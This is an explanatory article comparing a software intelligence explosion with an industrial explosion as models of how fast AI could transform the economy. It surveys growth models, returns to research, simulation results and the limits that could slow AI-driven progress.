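# Software intelligence explosion or industrial explosion: two models of how fast AI could transform the economy

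## The two explosions and the arithmetic of growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the economy through software or through physical production, and researchers disagree about which would determine the speed of the change. AI systems already help to build their successors. If they took over all AI research, AI might make years of progress within months on existing computer chips. In physical production, automated machines would have to build factories, power plants and more machines before output could rise very far. That growth would come later, though it could still be very fast. Many economists expect neither kind of transformation and forecast growth of a few per cent a year.

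A *software intelligence explosion* is a large speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth of physical output once automated machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. Both depend on a feedback loop in which what one round produces does the work of the next. The loops differ mainly in how long a round takes.

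### Four feedback loops

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break the software loop into two steps. AI systems that can do AI research and development (R&D) enlarge a company's effective research staff. That staff then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data, code, and the way a laboratory organises its work. A round of the loop can take weeks or months, because a company can use an improved system to develop its successor almost immediately. Training a large new model still takes three months or more, which may limit the pace.

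Chan and colleagues point out that such loops are not new, since better chips have long run better tools for designing chips. AI would differ in how much of the work the product itself does. Even so, AI that contributes to better AI (*recursive self-improvement*) does not necessarily speed up progress. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four possible results: runaway growth in capability, a steeper trend, a one-time boost, or just enough help to maintain the present trend. The result depends largely on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

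*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes the industrial loop as robot factories that build more and better robot factories. No single robot needs to copy itself, because machines that make parts for one another would reproduce as a group. Each round takes months or years, for two reasons. A complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train, and a company that can run millions of copies of a trained AI system would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design. The loop would probably also start later than the software loop, because AI can learn office work from existing documents and messages, while data on physical work cost far more to gather.

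Another Forethought note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), distinguishes two further loops that lie between these. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design now done by firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips run more AI, and more capable AI, which designs better chips. The design work happens on computers, but the results still have to be manufactured, and hardware improvements typically wait on production and construction cycles that last years. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, whose output runs more AI. That loop needs machines that can do construction and manufacturing, so it is already physically part of the industrial explosion, although its product is computing power.

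### Where the ideas come from

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the software argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, reprinted at organism.earth). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve, and it leaves open the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

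In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson divided economic history into eras, each with a roughly constant *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each transition multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. If another transition did the same, Hanson wrote, the world economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by his factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. Two transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third, and Hanson himself said that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue.

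Hanson's account of the cause holds up better than his extrapolation. He argued that only a change affecting nearly the whole economy could produce such a jump, which ruled out most candidates. Manufacturing, for example, made up less than 10% of American output, so even a spectacular advance there would do little for the total. Wages, by contrast, made up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that did most mental work as well as people would relieve the economy's one permanent shortage, that of labor. Firms could make these machines far faster than families and schools can raise and train workers, and their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Hanson stressed that none of this required the machines to become more intelligent over time. He thought the kind of intelligence explosion Good described was unlikely any time soon, and he expected the first such machines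 to be computer copies of scanned human brains.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) models AI research and economic growth in a single simulation. Tom Davidson used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap between the two in "effective compute", which is the product of the quality of AI software, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars a developer spends on the largest training run. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

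Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% mark. In his detailed model, human effort alone crosses that gap in about 12 years. When AI does a growing part of the research, the time falls to about 5 years. When he ran the model many times with varied assumptions, the median was about 3 years, but 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years, so the estimate is very uncertain. These figures describe what AI *could* do. Davidson left delays in deployment out of the simulation, and he warned that capabilities might grow explosively while the economy responded little or very late.

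Davidson's model combined the feedback loops in software, hardware and spending. The Forethought notes of 2025 examined how each loop would behave alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse placed a "technology explosion" between the other two, a period in which AI systems doing research speed up science and engineering generally, perhaps by enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. The results would include better robots, which would start the industrial explosion.

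### Doubling times, levels and rates

Claims about the economy mostly concern gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians count each thing once, so if a miller sells flour for $1 and a baker turns it into a loaf that sells for $4, the loaf adds $4 to GDP, not $5. Real GDP leaves out changes in the general price level. As Davidson explains for the funder Coefficient Giving, real GDP can grow because people make more things, such as twice as many loaves, or more valuable things, such as the same number of much better loaves.

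World output grows at around 3% a year, according to the head of the International Monetary Fund (quoted in Khaleej Times, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). Davidson reserves the term *explosive growth* for 30% a year, ten times that rate. Because growth compounds, modest differences in yearly rates lead to large differences in the size of the economy over time. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

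| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend reading such a table from right to left. People have little feeling for growth rates, so they should first decide how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, then work out the rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7% growth a year, although it sounds like a lot. A rate of 16.6% makes people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. If the economy grows at only 2% for the first five years, it has to grow at about 6% a year for the next ten to double by the end of the fifteenth.

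A rise in the *level* of output differs from a rise in its *growth rate*, and forecasters often confuse the two. A tool that makes the economy 7% more productive and takes ten years to spread raises the level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a gain of that size into 0.68% a year. After the ten years, growth falls back to its old rate, although the economy stays 7% larger than it would have been. If growth instead rises from 2% to 3% and stays there, the economy is about a third larger after 30 years than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

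Most technologies have worked in the first way, at least locally. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines in which productivity in a trade rises quickly once the technology becomes worth adopting there, and then the gain is complete. If AI brings a long series of such gains, total growth depends on how closely they follow one another and how much of the economy each covers.

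A one-time gain can be very large. Forethought describes an early stage of the industrial explosion in which AI directs human workers, advising them individually in real time through cameras and microphones and reorganising whole firms around what it learns. Forethought roughly guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Spread over 15 years, that would look like 16.6% annual growth. The growth would then stop because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, and any further growth would have to come from machines that build more machines.

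### Complements and substitutes

Whether a gain in one part of the economy lifts the whole depends on how the parts work together. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers and bakes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity is 0.6. It is below 1 because the extra bakers must share the same ovens. Bakers and ovens are *complements* because a shortage of one limits the use of the other. A mixing machine and a baker who kneads by hand are *substitutes* because either can do the other's job.

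The same distinction applies across the economy. Hanson observed that tasks are mostly complements, while people and machines can be substitutes within a single task. When machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, car design became more valuable and designers' wages rose. Saddle makers and stable hands earned less because cars replaced horses. Hanson judged that the complementary effect has usually been stronger so far, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use this to explain why two centuries of mechanisation never set off an industrial explosion. Machines accumulated, but each still needed people, so the supply of people limited output. If AI and dextrous robots could substitute for almost all skilled labour, that limit would disappear.

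Even if AI can automate almost all tasks, the few that remain could limit total output if other tasks depend on them, however cheap everything else becomes. Economists call such a task a *weak link*. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work by Jones and Tonetti, who model AI automating both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. In their model, growth still slows when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. This second kind of elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another, and a value below one means that the tasks are complements.

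### The positions

Chan and colleagues give a current statement of the software-first position. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They judge on preliminary evidence that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They are more guarded about the effects outside the laboratory, since even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay *Situational Awareness* and suggested that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more. People can expect a fast software loop without expecting growth that high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, has said that he expects growth of 5% a year until that happens.

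Forethought's researchers expect both explosions. In their account, the intelligence explosion comes first and produces the AI that runs the robots, and the industrial explosion starts later and more slowly. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. The growing industrial base would then multiply the energy and chips available for AI. The two models therefore conflict only in part, and a person can accept both. The remaining dispute is over how long the interval between the explosions lasts and how much the economy can change during it with existing machines and buildings.

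The research organisation Epoch AI instead emphasises AI doing ordinary work across all sectors. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, Epoch's simulation of AI and the economy. With the default settings, economic growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and growth passes 30% a year when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70% of them. The result surprised Epoch's researchers. It is also hard to reconcile with severe weak links, because it requires that a great abundance of some goods and services can make up for the relative scarcity of others.

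Moll and Imas represent the economists who expect ordinary growth, though they think the explosion in capabilities is already under way. They also grant that a textbook growth model, with a few innocuous-looking numbers, will produce an economic explosion once capital can replace labour. They object that such models assume a lot, including fast automation in every sector and buyers for all the extra output. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year in advanced economies a far more reasonable baseline than 10%, and they regard even that as a massive change. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, which leaves room for an industrial explosion later in the century.

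## Theory: when AI research by AI speeds up and when it fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how fast technology improves when research effort grows but new ideas get harder to find. He meant it as a model of technological progress in general, but much of the recent theory of the software intelligence explosion starts from it.

### The Jones equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the equation to AI. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it reads:

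rate of improvement = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach a given level of AI capability. L is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them try the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, this growth rate falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

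Steady progress therefore requires a growing research staff. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, and then A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the *returns to research*, r, or the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a stable rate. As long as people do the research, a high r lets a company hire fewer of them. It can't make progress speed up by itself, because better algorithms don't produce more people.

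### When AI takes the researchers' place

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Labour is then the stock of chips, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) substitutes this product for L in the Jones equation, and the growth rate becomes C^λ · A^(λ−β).

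Because C is constant, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but his threshold is the same.) This means that doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Since each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, research effort then more than doubles again.

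To see how far apart the two outcomes are, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 29 months |
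| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

With r at 0.7, efficiency never stops rising, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, so progress fades. With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. Mathematicians call the point where a quantity becomes infinite a *singularity*. One can use the model without believing in infinite efficiency, because the singularity is a sign that something the equation leaves out must take over before then. In this example, the twentieth doubling would last only about 12 hours, which is hard to reconcile with how people train and test AI.

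A developer that wants to slow the loop could divert some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. In the example above, diverting half from the start would move it from 41 months to 82. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the developer would have to divert a growing share. With r at about 1.4, that share would be 47% when capability reaches ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times.

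### Loops with several links

The simple model has a single link from better algorithms to more research. In practice, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each link an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, and add up the strengths of all the loops. If the total exceeds 1, progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers and chips stop growing. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

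Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and that models 1% more capable speed up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress fades. If the second link strengthens from 0.5 to 0.7, the total rises to 1.06 and progress accelerates. A modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore change the outcome. Because the elasticities multiply, the loop has no effect if any one of them is zero, however large the others are.

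Fully automating AI research therefore does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to Good's 1965 argument. AI takes over the researchers' work, but ideas don't become easier to find. A company that automated all its research with r at 0.7 might progress much faster at first, because it could suddenly run a huge number of AI researchers. After that, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

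The loop also needs only *narrow capabilities*, those that help improve algorithms, so it could accelerate without an equal gain in *broad capabilities*, which produce value across the economy.

### Why spurts are likely

Elasticities can change as AI improves, so acceleration may begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model development than with others, and they expect temporary growth spurts as a result.

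If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts total computation from 2 units to 1.1, and even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total only to 1. Progress therefore stalls unless AI learns to improve the first process too.

Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's potential, no programmer, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster. Testing new model designs takes many more resources.

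A measured loop strength therefore applies to the present and is a poor guide to how long acceleration will last. Ord argues that measurements over any limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an eventual singularity unless researchers make strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Strong returns later can make up for weak returns now, or the reverse. He still counts a measured strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and recommends watching whether the strength is rising or falling.

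### Efficiency and capability

To replace human labour with AI labour, the equation treats a more efficient AI model as a larger workforce. Ord observes that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since the equation does not make individual AI researchers smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

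Others think the standard equation errs in the opposite direction. In it, only the total amount of labour matters, so enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research output AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

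The tasks in this model are complements, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by only about 6 if it covers half of the tasks, and by about 370 if it covers 90%. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines the pace.

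Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks they keep shrinks fast enough.

This differs from the sums that Cunningham and colleagues use. In an extension of their model, the efficiency of running AI has its own feedback loop, which can push the total above 1 when the main loop falls short. The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loops at one moment. A gain on one side can make up for weakness on the other for a while, but if research tasks are complements, the gain becomes less valuable as the imbalance grows.

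Tadepalli also ran the model on historical data, using 200,000 random draws to represent the uncertainty. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, which held in 80% of draws. But the model leaves out *experimental compute*, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. It also counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency, so it may miss one way an explosion could happen.

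### A simulation of the explosion

The conditions so far determine whether progress accelerates, but not how far it would go in a year. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated that in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed from then on.

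Most of the results depend on three numbers. One is the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress accelerates as soon as the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden let it range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed amount of experimental compute. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of about 15, and a survey of five AI researchers gave about 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer put the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious.

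Estimates of the returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median of 1.2 is based on historical data and several judgement-based adjustments. On these assumptions, progress initially accelerates in about 60% of cases. The third number is the distance to a ceiling on software efficiency, estimated at 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there. At the median, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so the explosion starts to slow long before software reaches the ceiling.

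A fourth number measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra AI labour, which determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. Its median is 0.3, compared with 1 in the worked example above. With r still at 2, a value of 0.3 would make each doubling only about 10% shorter than the last, and the singularity would arrive after about ten years instead of 41 months. Progress can therefore accelerate gently even when r is well above 1.

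The table gives the probability that AI makes at least the stated amount of progress within the stated time. A year of progress means the progress that chips and software together produce in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of AI progress with chips held fixed requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Version of the simulation | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
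|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining of models | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. A similar advance from AI that already matches top human researchers would probably produce systems well beyond people in many fields. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

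The headline figures depend heavily on the initial speed-up. A constant sixfold speed-up would deliver three years of AI progress in one year, and about 60% of the speed-ups in the assumed range are at least that large. Ten years of progress in one year would take a constant twentyfold speed-up, and about 17% of the range exceeds that. Both shares are close to the simulation's results, presumably because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly offset each other. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 can therefore still expect a very fast year. Expecting a small initial speed-up is a much stronger reason to disagree with the headline figures.

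That speed-up might be smaller if weaker AI systems had already found the easy improvements. The version with gradual automation accounts for this by starting with AI that adds only 10% to the pace and increasing its contribution over five years. The resulting explosion is larger. But because this version begins earlier, it also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so the result doesn't show that gradual automation by itself makes an explosion bigger.

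### Limits to working in parallel

In the Jones equation, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

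AI research is also hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel. Many experiments consist of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing and coordinating research to the model. The pace of progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or research effort. If coordination improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the algorithms improve, an explosion still happens, though later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without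 making it climb indefinitely. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to guarantee one.

AI researchers have some advantages over people here. New copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and experiment logs instantly, and don't need years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, which would help even if adding more of them did not. But for now, copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, so a large team of them has less variety of thought than a human team of the same size. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasting its timing from workforce growth alone, and he notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly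 coordination can improve.

### Retraining and the length of a round

If every improvement required a new three-month training run, that delay would soon limit how much the loop could accelerate. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a developer can use some efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. If training becomes twice as efficient, the developer can produce an equally capable model in half the time.

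On Davidson's median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

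A rougher model in the same note shows a much larger delay. It assumes that the first AI to automate research arrives suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. In a typical case, software takes about 5 months to reach the singularity without retraining and 16 months with it. Forethought concludes that under these assumptions an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. If developers have already cut training runs to 30 days, retraining only about doubles the time. Some improvements, such as better tools or cheaper ways to run a finished model, also need no new training run. However, the reply assumes that developers can keep spreading training over more chips at once. If too many of the calculations have to happen in sequence, retraining could slow the loop far more.

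Data could add another delay. Developers now get much of their best training material from human experts, who can't supply examples of work beyond their own ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI would have to produce those examples itself and that this would slow progress. It argues that the feedback loop would continue, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, already generates some data that is better than what humans produce. That method works best where a computer can check the answer, so the argument is more convincing for mathematics and code than for research judgement.

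Ord generalises the point about training time. He calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless it shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and each can add only a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date. Even equal small gains would produce a singularity if each round took half as long as the one before.

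The Jones model leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back instantly. In practice, a round of improvement can take seconds for changes to the code around a model, months for training, and decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early if the rest of the system stays the same. He thinks a minimum time per round is especially likely, which would make very fast growth more realistic than a singularity.

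### How high the ceiling might be

Even a fast loop achieves little if software has little room to improve. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would carry algorithmic progress beyond a factor of ten. That is about one year of AI progress at recent rates, so if they are right, the simulation's result of three years of progress in one year is impossible. The lowest ceiling used in the simulation is a factor of a million, which easily allows three years of progress but not ten.

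Forethought's estimate starts from the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, on a common estimate, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI to automate research will take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore cut the calculations needed by a factor of about 10,000, with a range from 100 to a million. They think a system could learn more efficiently than the brain, because people see little data relative to the number of connections in their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and have nerves that carry signals slowly. They multiplied guesses for such factors to get a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^14, then lowered the top to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

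The total, between a million and 10^16, is far larger than anything researchers have observed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Extrapolating from that to a factor of a million or more depends heavily on trusting the comparison with brains. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty.

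A fixed supply of chips might also limit how far software can improve. Many past algorithmic gains worked best, or only, at large scale. If that remains true, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could discover excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues counter that developers may have found such algorithms because their supply of chips kept growing. A developer with a fixed supply would have reason to look for improvements that work at smaller scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

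Ord distinguishes the ultimate limits of intelligence from nearer ones, such as the best that neural networks or the available training data allow. An explosion could stop at one of the nearer limits, leaving AI well short of perfect reasoning. In one plausible course he sketches, progress speeds up as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off. The middle stage could matter a great deal even without a singularity, because AI that made research just ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

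## Theory: how automation reaches the whole economy

Whether faster progress in AI research raises economic output depends on how much of the economy's work machines can take over, and on how much the work left to people limits the rest. Ten years of research progress in one year would not by itself produce more houses, meals or hospital beds.

### Capital that does the work of labour

Economists usually start from Robert Solow's growth model. An economy produces output Y with capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, at a level of technology A. Each year people invest a share s of output in new capital, while a share δ of the old capital wears out. Two lines of algebra compare an economy where labour is scarce with one where machines can do all the work:

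Labour scarce: Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), so capital grows at the rate sA · (L/K)^(1−α) − δ

Machines do all the work: Y = A · K, so capital grows at the rate sA − δ

In the first line, α is about one third, so doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%. A second lorry adds little if there is nobody to drive it. As K grows, L/K shrinks, and growth falls until new investment only replaces what wears out. In the second line, the growth rate doesn't depend on K. An economy of self-driving lorries and automated lorry factories never runs short of drivers, so it can keep growing at the same rate without new ideas.

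That rate need not be high. In the second line, A is the output a machine yields each year as a share of its cost. If A is one third, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, capital grows at 3.3% a year, close to the world economy's present growth rate. At the same rates of investment and wear, 30% growth would require machines that yield 1.4 times their cost every year. Cunningham (2025), in a collection of AI growth forecasts, reports a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%.

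Machines could also improve technology. In their survey of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek distinguish capital that can "self-replicate" in production from capital that can "self-improve" through research. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by α% directly, and that the research this capital does improves technology by another r%. Growth then speeds up if α + r is greater than 1.

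This condition helps explain why Davidson and MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, consider the case for a self-feeding loop stronger in industry than in software. If machines can do all the work and nothing else is scarce, doubling the machines doubles output, so α is 1 and any positive return to research makes growth accelerate. But if the stock of chips is fixed, a second copy of a program adds nothing, because it shares the chips with the first. In that case α is 0, and the software loop accelerates only if r itself exceeds 1. The comparison concerns whether each loop would keep speeding up, not how soon it would start.

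Land, ores or energy could keep α below 1 even in a fully automated economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered this in a 2023 review, which made the general case for explosive growth before most of the models in this section were published. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they found that growth could still accelerate with α as low as 0.68. That implies an economy-wide r of about 0.32, far less than the software loop needs.

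The Foundation objects that research productivity is falling sharply and that the argument needs "mammoth assumptions". The first objection has limited force because the estimate of r already includes the fall in research productivity. The assumption that labour can become entirely unnecessary is much harder to defend, and most of the disagreement among economists is about what happens while labour is still needed.

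### Growth before full automation

Epoch AI's GATE simulation covers that intermediate period. In it, growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The simulation treats AI as a workforce that grows with the number of chips, their performance and the efficiency of the algorithms. Spending more adds AI workers immediately, while the human workforce grows slowly regardless of spending.

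Tasks in GATE are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the tasks left to people limit output. Epoch AI found that even much stricter limits usually didn't prevent a large acceleration in growth. Its researchers then added three more obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much work AI will eventually be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which matches the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century.

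The same simulation also produced 23% growth for 2027 by default, which Epoch AI calls far too aggressive to be plausible. One reason is that GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because replacing the world's $50 trillion of annual wages would be so valuable. OpenAI's Stargate, the largest project at the time, had commitments of $500 billion. Adding investor uncertainty and developers' limited share of the gains lowers GATE's figure only to about 15% of world output. Epoch AI cannot say which missing factor explains the difference.

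GATE also omits the time firms take to adopt a technology and the robots needed for manual tasks. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, adds that real investors ignore benefits to others and dangers such as weapons and political instability. He also asks for better justification of several assumptions. Other limitations could make growth faster than GATE predicts, because it leaves out improvements in general technology and cannot represent a software intelligence explosion. The model is good evidence that standard economics permits very fast growth before full automation, but it does not reliably predict when that growth would start.

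### Loops that reinforce each other

In GATE, growth comes mainly from spending more on AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in several sectors, where progress in one speeds up research in others. In the technological loop, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. The paper defines "explosive" growth as growth that keeps speeding up, whatever its rate.

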